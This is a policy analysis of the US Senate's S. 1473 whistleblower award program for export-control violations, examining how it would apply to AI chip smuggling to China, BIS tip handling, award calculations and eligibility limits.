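Inspections can help check an informant's claims. A competitor might falsely accuse a buyer of smuggling, and an inspection that finds the right machines running would clear the buyer. Tips could also help BIS, which has few officers for this work, choose which warehouses to visit.

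### Shipping and company records

Exporters tell the US government the buyer, value and type of most commercial shipments, so officials can search for odd patterns without visiting anyone. Company registers and bank records provide more information. A real-estate firm with no property deals that buys hundreds of AI chips should stand out if someone compares the records.

Customs data can also reveal a route that no single document shows. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A smuggler has a strong reason to hide the destination from Malaysian customs but less to hide from Chinese officials, since the shipment breaks American rules. Part of such a gap can have innocent explanations. For instance, China may list Malaysia as the origin of a server that Malaysia recorded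 as an export to Hong Kong. But such explanations seem unlikely to account for all of the $3.2 billion difference.

Still, investigators need a shipper's name, which the gap does not reveal. An accountant at the intermediary could supply the name and the invoice. Records also depend on what people declare, so a search for servers won't find chips exported as "adapter modules".

Investigators need records even when they have a good informant, since a court will want more than one person's word. Records also cover parts of the trade where nobody is willing to talk. To make records harder to fake, CSIS proposes that the government certify chip distributors, require them to use approved logistics companies, and replace paper waybills, the documents that travel with a shipment, with digital ones. The logistics companies, including freight forwarders, would have to report to BIS, whereas S. 1473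 would reward their employees for reporting.

### What chipmakers check themselves

Nvidia has a team that assesses customers and looks for warning signs before a sale. In late 2026 it added a chief compliance officer, a vice president for global intelligence and a board committee on export controls, according to *Statement of Jensen Huang*, its chief executive's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (Huang, 2026).

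At the hearing, Huang told the committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang also insisted that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. The admission was a considerable change from May 2025, when, as Grunewald recalls, Huang had seen no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China.

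Huang wrote that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not suspected Megaspeed. Even if this is true, it shows the limit of checks on customers. Megaspeed was a large customer that bought openly, and the questions about it concern what happened to the servers after it bought them. Huang concluded that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

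Chipmakers have information that outsiders lack, such as order histories and requests for technical support. But they also profit from sales, so the rest of the company may value a customer that the compliance team finds suspicious. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profit ahead of national security. An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a warning sign could report it directly to BIS. Few employees see all the orders, though, so the company's own analysts may spot a pattern across customers that no single informant would.

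### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act aims to make chips traceable. Moolenaar and seven other House members introduced it in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored a Senate companion. It is one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders were adding to the defense bill in early December 2026. *Moolenaar* (2025), from the House Select Committee on China, lists the bill's main parts: a way to verify where advanced chips are, a requirement that chipmakers report credible signs of diversion, and a study of further safeguards.

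One way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted computer in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the message and reply together traveled at most 3,000 kilometers. The chip is therefore within 1,500 kilometers of Kuala Lumpur and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without stealing the key or otherwise defeating the chip's security.

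The bill does not require this method. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, as quoted in the critical blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's premises. Rehman objects that such audits need not be random, so a buyer could prepare for them. The Super Micro case suggests that this is a serious weakness. If Commerce chose only scheduled audits, the bill would add little to the checks that dummy servers have allegedly defeated.

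The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the tracking requirements as untested and possibly infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America, which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. The association and Foster could both be right, since engineers may know how to build a system that nobody has yet tried on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners want to defeat it.

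Nvidia has since taken some voluntary steps toward tracking its chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and can indicate which country they are in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software for customers outside the United States that are "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The software can track processors for US government audits, according to Faisal. This weakens the argument that tracking is impractical, though it is easier to track chips when an honest cloud company agrees to run the software than when a smuggler has them.

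The requirement also does not cover a company that buys servers and claims to use them itself, as the intermediary in the Super Micro case did. A smuggler could keep a diverted server off the internet or never install the software. If every chip were supposed to report, a missing report would at least be a warning sign, and the March version of the Chip Security Act would require a report to BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited destinations. Unlike a reward program, this could expose a diversion even if everyone involved kept quiet.

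Location alone would not show who is using a chip. A data center's staff would know from customer accounts and payments whether it was serving Chinese companies without the necessary licence. They could also explain why a chip had stopped responding, which might mean smuggling or just a power cut.

The March text gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the first tracking requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. If the defense bill became law in December 2026 with that deadline, chips could be exported without a tracking mechanism until late 2027. The requirement applies to chips when they are exported or change hands abroad, so it would probably do little to locate those already in China.

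## From a tip to an investigation

Under S. 1473, someone who has seen a diversion or worked one out from records would report it to the Secretary of Commerce, which in practice means BIS. BIS would then have 60 days to decide whether the report is credible and, if so, open an investigation.

### Who counts as a whistleblower

The US Senate's *SA 5445* (2026), the amendment that became the bill's text, defines a whistleblower as any individual, or two or more acting jointly, who gives the Secretary information about a possible violation of the export controls. Whistleblowers don't have to be US citizens, live in the United States or work for the company they report. That suits chip smuggling, where the best witnesses often work for an intermediary in Southeast Asia. A company cannot be a whistleblower, but an employee who learns that a competitor is diverting servers could file in their own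 name.

The bill excludes federal employees acting within the scope of their duties. A customs inspector who opens a mislabeled crate at work doesn't need a reward for doing the job. The exclusion would probably not apply to a Forest Service ranger who learns outside work that a relative repacks servers for smugglers. The bill doesn't mention state or foreign officials, so a Malaysian customs officer fits the definition, regardless of whether Malaysian law allows the officer to take the money.

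The bill also excludes anyone on the Entity List, the Denied Persons List or the Treasury Department's list of "specially designated nationals and blocked persons", whose property the United States has frozen. This applies only to individuals who are listed themselves, so a Huawei engineer who knows where a batch of chips came from could still file, even though Huawei is on the Entity List. The definition also doesn't exclude people who took part in the smuggling.

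A person can be a whistleblower without telling BIS anything new, although new information matters for the award. The 60-day deadline applies to any "report from a whistleblower", so BIS would apparently have to assess even a report that only repeated an earlier one.

### What counts as original information

To earn an award, a whistleblower must supply "original information", which has to meet all of these conditions:

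- It comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis.
- The Secretary does not know it from any other source.
- It does not come exclusively from an allegation in a court or administrative hearing, a government report, audit or investigation, or the news media, unless the whistleblower was the source of the allegation.
- The person gives it voluntarily, without a request from the Secretary or any other government official.

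Suppose a warehouse worker in Penang photographs colleagues peeling Nvidia labels off servers bound for Shenzhen. The worker saw this in person rather than learning of it from a newspaper or a hearing, so the photographs are original information if BIS does not already know about it and no official has asked for them.

The worker's information might not count as voluntary if BIS agents visit the warehouse first. An answer to an agent's direct question would not be voluntary. If the agent asked only the employer for records, the Senate text does not make clear whether the worker could still volunteer the photographs. The Securities and Exchange Commission settled this point for its own program in 2011 and does not treat a request to an employer as a request to all its employees, according to Cooley's *Final Whistleblower Rules*.

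A strict reading of "without any request" would also cause problems after a report arrives. If the worker sends three photographs and an agent calls back to ask for the rest, the worker would be providing those on request. BIS would presumably not want to punish people for cooperating, but the text does not rule out this reading.

An analyst in London might find, using only public shipping records, that a Malaysian importer of Nvidia servers shares an address with a company that ships "computer parts" to Hong Kong. This finding would probably qualify as original information, because the bill accepts a person's own analysis and shipping records are not allegations. The commission's definition, in the eCFR, is nearly identical. Under the commission's rules, "independent knowledge" cannot come from public sources, but analysis of public material counts if it reveals something not generally known.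 The Senate text defines neither independent knowledge nor analysis.

The analyst may find it harder to show that BIS did not already know. The clue may have been in the US government's own export records for months, and BIS could argue that it therefore knew. The better reading is that having a record is different from noticing what it implies. Otherwise, the bill's acceptance of analysis would be little help to anyone who works with export data.

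Finally, suppose an accountant at the Penang warehouse reports the same repacking a week after the worker. The accountant's report is not original because BIS already knows, even though the accountant could not have known that somebody else had filed. But if the accountant attaches an invoice naming the Chinese buyer, and BIS did not have it, that part is new. Under the commission's rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), a later informant gets credit for information that "materially adds" to what the commission already has. The Senate text has no such test, so BIS would have to decide how much a second report must add. The worker and the accountant could avoid the problem by filing together.

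The requirement that BIS not already know about a violation could even hurt the person who first raised the alarm. The accountant might tell the company's lawyers, who then report the violation to BIS before the accountant does. The commission's rule makes an exception for an informant who was the original source, but the Senate text makes one only for public allegations. The same thing could happen to a worker who talks to a journalist, if BIS reads the article before the worker's report arrives. BIS could solve this by deciding that a company or newspaper repeating the whistleblower's account is not an "other source", though it would not have to.

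Companies also have a reason to report quickly. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, part of the Export Administration Regulations, a company can reduce its penalty by disclosing its own violation, but only if the disclosure arrives before the government has learned much the same thing elsewhere and started an inquiry. An employee who raises a problem internally could therefore give the employer a head start in reporting it to the bureau.

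### Filing a report

BIS would have 120 days after the bill became law to open a secure portal on a public website or update an existing one. The portal would accept reports of illegal exports that have happened, are under way or are about to happen.

People could also report anonymously, with or without a lawyer. A lawyer could relay questions and updates from BIS without revealing the client's name, and could later show who had sent the report. To receive an award, the informant must submit the information under penalty of perjury, and BIS may also require their name before it pays.

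The bill describes anonymous filing as "an alternative" to the portal. Read literally, this would let BIS require names on the portal and accept anonymous reports only by another route, such as mail. That would be a step backward, since BIS's current online form accepts anonymous tips.

### The 60-day decision and the updates

Within 60 days of receiving a report, BIS must decide whether it is credible and, if it is, open a "formal investigation". BIS must pursue the investigation "with urgency" and finish it in a reasonable time. The bill defines neither "credible" nor "formal investigation". BIS could call a report credible just because the account is consistent, or it could require documents first.

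Sixty days is long compared with how quickly chips can be smuggled. In the Super Micro case, half a billion dollars' worth of servers were allegedly shipped to China in about three weeks. If a warehouse worker had reported the first truck, BIS could have made its decision more than a month after the last truck left and still met its deadline. BIS could move faster, but the bill has no emergency procedure for goods that are about to leave.

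BIS must update the whistleblower within 90 days of the report and at least every 90 days after that. It may leave out anything that could compromise an investigation, including whether one exists, so an update could simply confirm that it has the report. This protects investigators from an informant who talks too much or is working for the smugglers, but the whistleblower may never learn whether BIS opened the investigation it was supposed to open.

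BIS may bar a person from filing if it has found "multiple" earlier reports from that person not credible. The bill does not define "multiple" or say how long a ban could last or how to appeal it. It also does not distinguish malicious reports from honest ones with too little evidence, so a port worker who twice reported suspicious crates in good faith could be barred from reporting again. BIS would find it hard to enforce a ban against someone who files anonymously, and it could not ban a person under this power for sending dozens of accurate reports about trivial violations.

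### If BIS misses a deadline

The U.S. Senate text sets no consequence for BIS if it misses the deadline. A report does not automatically count as credible after 60 days, and the only right to sue that the bill creates is for employees whose employers retaliate against them. BIS also would not have to tell Congress how often it missed the deadline.

It appears that a whistleblower could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies must act, if the agency failed to do what the bill requires. People can often use that act to make an agency carry out a statutory duty, but the U.S. Code exempts functions under ECRA's export control provisions from the act's rules on judicial review. The new section 1761A would be among those provisions. The exemption has two exceptions, neither of which concerns tips.

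Courts can still review an agency's action if it plainly exceeds the agency's legal powers, but such claims rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022), a textile mill in Xinjiang challenged its place on the Entity List, arguing that ECRA did not let the Commerce Department list companies for human rights abuses. A federal appeals court ruled that the mill was unlikely to succeed because it had to show that the department had violated a "clear and mandatory" limit. Katsas, who wrote the opinion, quoted an earlier case that compared such claims to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

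A whistleblower might have a better case than the mill did, because the bill sets a specific deadline of 60 days and says the Secretary "shall" decide by then. But even if the whistleblower won, a judge could at most order BIS to make a decision, and BIS could then decide that the report was not credible.

### How BIS takes tips now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already takes tips through a telephone hotline and an online form, the *Confidential Enforcement Lead/Tip Form*. People can name the companies involved, upload documents and choose to stay anonymous, though BIS warns that it may be unable to investigate an anonymous tip that lacks detail. People who give their names can ask BIS to limit who inside the bureau sees their names. An agent may get in touch if BIS needs more information. In an older version, *Reporting Possible Violations*, BIS told people that it would not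 reply by email but that an agent would usually telephone.

| | Tips to BIS today | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous tips | Yes, including online | Yes, as an alternative to the portal |
| Deadline for a first decision | None | 60 days |
| Investigation | BIS chooses which tips to pursue | BIS must investigate every credible report |
| Updates to the informant | No promise of any | At least every 90 days |
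| Repeated reports that are not credible | No stated limit | BIS may bar the person |
| Reward | No offer on the form | Possible share of the fine |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may already have some power to pay informants. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) contains standard wording that lets it spend funds on "awards of compensation to informers" under ECRA. But the wording sets no percentage or procedure, so an employee deciding whether to risk a career could hardly count on an award. S. 1473 would also publicly offer awards within a stated range.

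In April 2023 Matthew Axelrod, then head of enforcement at BIS, announced another kind of reward, this one for companies. A company whose tip led to action against someone else could earn credit in a later case of its own, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations* explains. This gives an exporter a reason to report a competitor but offers nothing to a warehouse worker. Torres Trade Law's *BIS to Industry Please Disclose Big Deal Violations* points out that an informant might also get cash from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which runs its own whistleblower program, if the tip involves a breach of economic sanctions. Many chip cases would not involve such a breach.

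In February 2026 BIS proposed adding questions to its online form so that it could sort tips more effectively. It estimated in the Federal Register (2026) that 660 people and companies would respond. That figure includes companies that report their own violations, so BIS expects fewer than 660 outside tips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reporting of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published the day after the Senate passed S. 1473, confirmed that the bureau would add the questions. The bureau could probably build the bill's portal on this form.

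### Whether BIS should have to investigate every credible report

A duty to investigate could make people more willing to come forward, since under the present system the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can set a sound tip aside. BIS acknowledged in its 2026 budget request that its agents' workload kept them from addressing many potential violations. Good tips can also save work. BIS said in its February notice that such information lets it investigate faster and more accurately than if it had to detect violations alone.

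But in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler (2026) described BIS enforcement staff as "overburdened, with more cases and leads than they can handle." In 2025 the bureau's field agents had an average of 23 cases each, while FBI and Homeland Security agents doing similar work typically had 6 to 10.

The extra load would depend mainly on how many reports arrived, which nobody knows. If rewards attracted 500 more tips a year and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found a fifth of them credible, it would have to open 100 more investigations, fewer than one for each of the roughly 150 criminal investigators it had in 2025. At the same rate, 5,000 more tips would mean nearly seven each. For comparison, the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 65 criminal convictions and 53 completed administrative cases in fiscal 2025.

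The bill would also limit the bureau's freedom to choose its cases. In February the Department of Commerce (2026) said that BIS had dealt with limited resources by focusing on cases likely to deter the most violations. Under the Senate text, a credible report would require a formal investigation whether it concerned one rifle scope or a thousand servers. The bill makes no exception for minor violations or for cases the FBI is already handling.

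In practice, BIS could weaken the duty by loosely interpreting terms the bill leaves undefined. It might open a file, make two phone calls, send a warning letter and call that a formal investigation. It already sends such letters, including 455 in fiscal 2025. Such a brief investigation would keep the workload down, but the whistleblower would gain little from the guarantee.

It would be worse if BIS raised its standard for credibility when it was busy. An overworked official facing the 60-day deadline for a decision the next day would have good reason to reject a borderline report, and the rejection would count against the person who sent it. The bill could have avoided this by keeping the deadline but letting BIS decline a credible report if the violation was minor or another agency was handling it.

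## Who can be paid, and how much

Under the Senate text, the Secretary of Commerce can pay a whistleblower only if the person's original information led to a fine under ECRA, not just to an investigation. The amount of the award depends on how much of that fine the government collects.

### The award formula

Under the Senate text, the Secretary "may pay" an award, so BIS could use a tip, fine the smuggler and still pay the whistleblower nothing. If it does pay, the awards for that fine must total between 10 and 30 percent of the amount collected.

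BIS must consider how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was when it sets the percentage, but the bill doesn't rank these factors. A photograph of serial numbers that lets agents stop a truck would probably earn more than an equally accurate account of a shipment that left two years ago. The factors don't include the risk the whistleblower took, or whether they first raised the problem at work. BIS could still consider such things when deciding whether to pay at all, because the bill doesn't limit the agency's reasons for refusing.

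A whistleblower who is refused an award would have little recourse. The bill provides no appeal, and ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review would probably cover refusals as well as missed deadlines.

Because of the perjury rule, someone who first calls the BIS hotline would need to follow up with a sworn statement to have any chance of an award.

Suppose an American distributor sells $50 million worth of servers to a Malaysian company, knowing that they will go on to China, and an employee reports it:

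1. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the shipment, or $100 million.
2. BIS settles with the distributor for $40 million.
3. The distributor pays $30 million and then runs out of money.
4. The award is 10 to 30 percent of $30 million, or $3 million to $9 million.

If two employees reported jointly, they would split the award equally and get $1.5 million to $4.5 million each, even if one of them supplied nearly all the evidence. If they reported separately, their awards could total no more than $9 million, but the bill has no rule for dividing the money. An employee with strong evidence might therefore do better to file alone, while a colleague with little evidence would gain from a joint report. Filing separately is risky, though, because the second report may no longer count as original.

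### Why seized chips would not count

The program's stated purposes are to reward information that leads to fines and information that leads to "the forfeiture of any property under section 1761(j)". But the clauses on who may receive an award and how much it can be mention only fines. This mismatch appears in both the official copy of the bill as passed and the amendment printed in the Congressional Record, so it isn't a transcription error.

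Tips that stop a shipment are the most valuable for national security, but they could pay the least. Suppose agents act on a tip and seize $50 million worth of servers at the port of Los Angeles, and the shell company that bought them disappears. The government can keep the servers without a conviction because forfeiture under section 1761(j) follows civil procedures, but the informant gets nothing. If the same servers had reached China and the tip had led to a $40 million fine on a solvent exporter, the informant could have received millions.

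A whistleblower would have only a weak argument that the purpose clause entitles BIS to pay for forfeitures, because the bill sets no percentage for them and the award fund would take in only fines. BIS might be able to pay under an older law instead. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 22, §401*, the older law lets the Commerce Department seize illegal exports and reward informers, but the rewards can come only from money set aside for them. That law wouldn't give an informant the 10 percent minimum.

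The bill omits criminal forfeiture. Under section 1760 of ECRA, codified in the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, a person convicted of violating the controls forfeits property used in the crime, the proceeds and the goods. Criminal forfeitures would not count even if Congress rewrote the award clauses to match the purpose clause, because the purpose clause cites only section 1761(j).

David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee that the bureau generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties in fiscal 2025 and more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures (Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). None of the property that the government seized in Operation Gatekeeper could have counted toward an award.

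Prosecutors can also divide a single payment between a fine and a forfeiture. Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, agreed in October 2026 to pay about $976,000 over sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer. Half was a criminal fine and half was forfeiture, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026). An award based on the fine alone would have been about $49,000 to $146,000. Including the forfeiture would have doubled it.

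An award also depends on the charges, because the fine must be "under this part", meaning the export control provisions of ECRA. Both civil and criminal fines qualify, since ECRA calls its civil penalty a fine. A tip that led only to a fine under the general smuggling law would earn nothing. Prosecutors used both laws in Operation Gatekeeper, and an informant has no say in which law they use.

### What recent penalties would have paid

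The table applies the formula to seven BIS penalties, assuming that an eligible whistleblower started each case and that the companies pay everything BIS did not suspend.

| Company and date | Goods or conduct | Penalty | Possible award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, April 2023 | Hard drives worth $1.1 billion, for Huawei | $300 million | $30 million to $90 million |
| Cadence, July 2025 | Chip design tools worth $45 million, for a Chinese military university | $95 million | $9.5 million to $28.5 million |
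| Exyte, January 2026 | Transfers within China to the chipmaker SMIC | $1.5 million | $150,000 to $450,000 |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Chipmaking equipment worth $126 million, for a company on the Entity List | $252 million | $25 million to $76 million |
| Teledyne FLIR, February 2026 | Thermal cameras | $1 million | $100,000 to $300,000 |
| Coastal PVA, April 2026 | Brushes worth $400,000, for SMIC | $1.7 million, suspended | Nothing |
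| Bosch, June 2026 | Sensors and software worth $72 million, for Huawei | $36.2 million, of which $3.6 million suspended | $3.3 million to $9.8 million |

The value of the goods does not reliably predict the award. Applied Materials paid the legal maximum of twice the value, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). Seagate's sales were worth almost nine times as much, but its fine was only about a fifth larger. The bureau's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) describes that fine as the largest standalone penalty in BIS history and more than twice Seagate's estimated profit on the sales. It was still far below the theoretical maximum of $2.2 billion. A whistleblower cannot object if BIS settles for less than it could have demanded.

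It can also take years to collect a fine. Seagate agreed to pay $15 million a quarter for five years, starting in October 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate Hit with $300 Million Fine for Shipping 7.4 Million HDDs*. The bill sets no deadline for paying whistleblowers, and in a case like this it would let BIS pay one $1.5 million to $4.5 million after each instalment or wait until the last instalment in 2028.

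A whistleblower might not have earned an award in the Seagate case. The company announced in September 2020 that it would keep doing business with Huawei, and its two competitors publicly stopped. To earn one, an insider would have needed to tell BIS something it couldn't learn from the news, such as which American technology Seagate's foreign factories used.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), the suspended $3.6 million was credit for profits that the company surrendered to the Justice Department. Surrendered profits are not a fine, so this credit between agencies reduces the possible award.

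Cadence had a similar arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) notes a separate agreement with prosecutors that included $45 million in forfeitures. The US Department of Justice put the net total at more than $140 million after the two agencies credited each other's payments. If BIS collected less than $95 million because of those credits, the award would be smaller than the table shows.

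Many cases are much smaller. Teledyne FLIR disclosed 19 alleged violations itself and paid $1 million (Crowell & Moring, 2026). In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, Grunewald (2025) calculates that the median annual total of civil and criminal penalties in export control cases since 1996 is $13 million, adjusted for inflation. In such a year, awards would total at most $3.9 million, even if whistleblowers had started every case. The House text would pay whistleblowers only if the collected fine exceeded $1 million, which would exclude a case like Teledyne FLIR's.

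A fine can lead to no award if BIS suspends it, because there is then no money to share. Coastal PVA, a small Californian manufacturer, committed 18 violations by selling brushes to two SMIC companies on the Entity List, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026). BIS fined it about four times the value of the goods, which was possible because the fixed maximum applies to each violation, but then suspended the fine. BIS alleged that Coastal had no formal export compliance policies or didn't know that it needed a licence, as Arnold & Porter (2026) explain. BIS may have good reasons to go easy on such a company, but an employee who reported it would go unpaid.

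Congress may raise the maximum fines. Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in November 2025 to increase the civil maximum from twice to four times the value of the transaction (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025). Senators John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, have a Senate version. Peters told the House subcommittee that ECRA's fines are too low to deter violators. For a $50 million shipment, the higher limit would raise the maximum fine from $100 million to $200 million and the largest possible award from $30 million to $60 million, but it would make no difference if the offender had no money.

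### Smugglers who cannot pay

None of the seven cases concerned smuggled AI chips. Most of the companies fined were established businesses, and their Chinese customers were often well known. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, found in May 2026 that almost all the recent BIS cases it reviewed involved sales to SMIC.

Established exporters have a strong reason to pay, because BIS can stop them from exporting if they don't. Exyte had to pay within 75 days to keep its export privileges, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). BIS also imposed a three-year export ban on Applied Materials but suspended it. Dibble, of the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, explains that BIS can activate the ban if the company fails to pay. Applied Materials sells chipmaking equipment around the world, so losing its export privileges could cost it much more than $252 million.

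This threat means little to a shell company set up for a few shipments. Its owner can close it, move the money and register another one. The award is 10 to 30 percent of what the company pays, so if BIS fined it $100 million and it paid nothing, the whistleblower would receive nothing.

Even a real business may be too small to pay a large penalty. The US Department of Justice accuses Greg Lui of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. If the government proved this, the maximum civil penalty would exceed $600 million, and the whistleblower's award could in theory reach about $180 million. But a middleman's profit may be only a small share of the value of the servers he handles. If Lui kept 5 percent of $300 million, he would have made $15 million, and some of that might already be gone. Prosecutors could also seek forfeiture of whatever was left, and forfeited money would not count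 toward an award.

Grunewald considers this the most important drawback of a reward program and the hardest to predict. He points out that AI chip smuggling often involves small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. To penalize a company with no American presence, BIS may need help from a foreign government with other priorities. The company may also be unable to pay a fine that reflects the value of the chips.

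This could weaken the incentive to inform. Suppose BIS has a 2 percent chance of collecting a $100 million fine from a shell company. Even if BIS were certain to impose the fine, the informant's expected award would be only $200,000 to $600,000, and the informant would most likely receive nothing. If a solvent company paid a $30 million fine, the informant would receive $3 million to $9 million.

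The incentive is therefore weakest for people who work at intermediaries, although they often know the most about a diversion. They might still report for reasons that exist without the bill, such as anger at an employer or concern about the chips' military uses.

Informants at an intermediary would have a better chance of an award if their evidence implicated a richer company. The award clause covers fines on anyone who violated the controls or caused a violation, not only the informant's employer. ECRA also prohibits selling, financing or forwarding an item while knowing that a violation is about to occur. If a bookkeeper at an intermediary in Malaysia had emails in which an American server company discussed a shipment's real destination, BIS could fine the American company, which has assets in the United States and wants to keep exporting.

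Such emails could be especially valuable because BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil fines without evidence that a company knew of a violation, Grunewald writes, though the law doesn't require that evidence. A whistleblower can't get an award this way if the smugglers deceived the seller and there is no one else to fine.

Some foreign companies can pay fines too. Grunewald gives the example of TSMC, which made chips that ended up with Huawei. He cites a Reuters report that TSMC could face a fine of more than $1 billion, and estimates that an insider who reported the matter early could have earned more than $150 million. TSMC has American customers and assets, so BIS has far more leverage over it than over a reseller with little more than a rented office. But the TSMC case was about making chips for a Chinese company, not diverting Nvidia servers.

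The bill thus gives people the strongest incentive to report large companies that sell carelessly or knowingly to prohibited buyers. This could still reduce smuggling indirectly, since the chips usually pass through such companies first. A distributor that fears being reported by its own employees might ask more questions about a customer in Malaysia.

### People the bill bars from payment

The Senate text rules out awards for information that people obtained through certain roles:

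- A partner, trustee, director or officer of an entity that runs "internal processes for legal violations" for the offender.
- An employee of an entity that conducts compliance or internal audits for the offender.
- An employee of a public accounting firm who was working on an engagement required by federal securities laws, "other than specific audits".

The bill also bars awards for information that anyone obtained by breaking federal or state criminal law, such as by hacking into a company's email.

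The restrictions on roles exist because companies already pay compliance officers and auditors to find violations. If these employees could also collect millions from BIS, they might let a small problem grow before reporting it, and colleagues might stop confiding in them. But these employees are often the first to see that the paperwork doesn't match the goods.

The bill doesn't make clear whom the first two restrictions cover. They refer to an entity that does certain work "for" the offender, which suggests an outside firm, so they might not cover the offender's own compliance staff. But if a company that audits itself also counts as such an entity, the second restriction could cover all its employees, including a warehouse worker who learned of the smuggling on the job. That would defeat much of the program's purpose, so BIS would probably apply the restriction only to people who do compliance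 or audit work, whether in-house or outside. The bill also doesn't explain which "specific audits" fall outside the accountants' restriction.

BIS would still have to assess a compliance officer's report even if the restrictions barred the officer from receiving an award. The restrictions apply only to information that came through the role, so a compliance officer who learned about a smuggling ring from a relative could still be paid.

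The bill does not expressly bar payment to people who took part in the smuggling, who often have the best evidence. BIS might argue that the rule against paying for information obtained through a crime excludes them. The more natural reading is that the rule concerns how someone got the evidence, so it would bar a burglar but not necessarily a driver who knew what was in the truck. BIS could also use its general power to refuse payment, which might make participants reluctant to come forward without a promise that they will be paid.

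A crime can disqualify a whistleblower from an award only if it violates US federal or state law. A Malaysian accountant who broke Malaysian secrecy law by copying invoices would not lose the award for that reason alone, but could be prosecuted in Malaysia.

Grunewald argues that people who staged a violation to collect the award would lose money if they had to pay the fine themselves, since a $10 million fine would bring an award of only $1 million to $3 million. An employee could profit by tricking an employer into a violation, but Grunewald knows of no such case in similar programs. His argument is weaker for a shell company, which might never pay its fine, but an unpaid fine would produce no award.

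### The exceptions and the 120-day wait

People excluded by these rules can still receive an award if one of three exceptions applies. The first covers whistleblowers who reasonably believe that BIS needs the information to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm". This is an odd test for export controls, because the harm from a diversion is to national security, and the smuggler, reseller and Chinese buyer may all profit. A compliance officer could perhaps argue that a future fine would hurt the company's shareholders, but BIS would not have to agree.

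The second exception applies if the whistleblower reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation into the misconduct. In the Super Micro case, for example, an auditor who discovered that someone had replaced the servers with dummies to fool Commerce Department inspectors could probably qualify. It is less clear whether deceiving only the company's own auditors would count, because the bill doesn't define "investigation".

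The third exception applies once 120 days have passed since the whistleblower gave the information to a supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer. The wait gives the company time to investigate, stop the shipments and perhaps report itself.

The bill doesn't make clear whether those 120 days must pass before a compliance officer goes to BIS or only before BIS pays. Under the second reading, the officer could tell a supervisor and BIS on the same day. That reading fits the text at least as well, since the provision limits payment and sets no date for reporting. It would also make the wait almost meaningless, because an investigation and a settlement usually take much longer than 120 days.

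At the pace alleged in the Super Micro case, a run of shipments would be over in three weeks. If a compliance officer reported the first shipment internally and then waited 120 days to tell BIS, BIS would hear from the officer more than three months after the last shipment. The company might also disclose the violation during those 120 days, and the officer could then lose the award because of the wait the exception requires.

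The exceptions may also be broader than senators intended. They lift the whole list of restrictions, including the one on evidence obtained through crime. Under a literal reading, an employee who hacked into a manager's email could show the messages to the chief legal officer, wait 120 days and become eligible for an award. BIS could still refuse to pay, and prosecutors could still charge the employee.

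### Would rewards weaken companies' own compliance systems?

Many companies want employees to report problems internally first. A compliance officer who hears about a suspicious order can stop the shipment the same day, whereas BIS would have 60 days just to decide whether the report was credible. Grunewald notes that the prospect of a large award could tempt employees to bypass the company, even if they were very unlikely to receive one.

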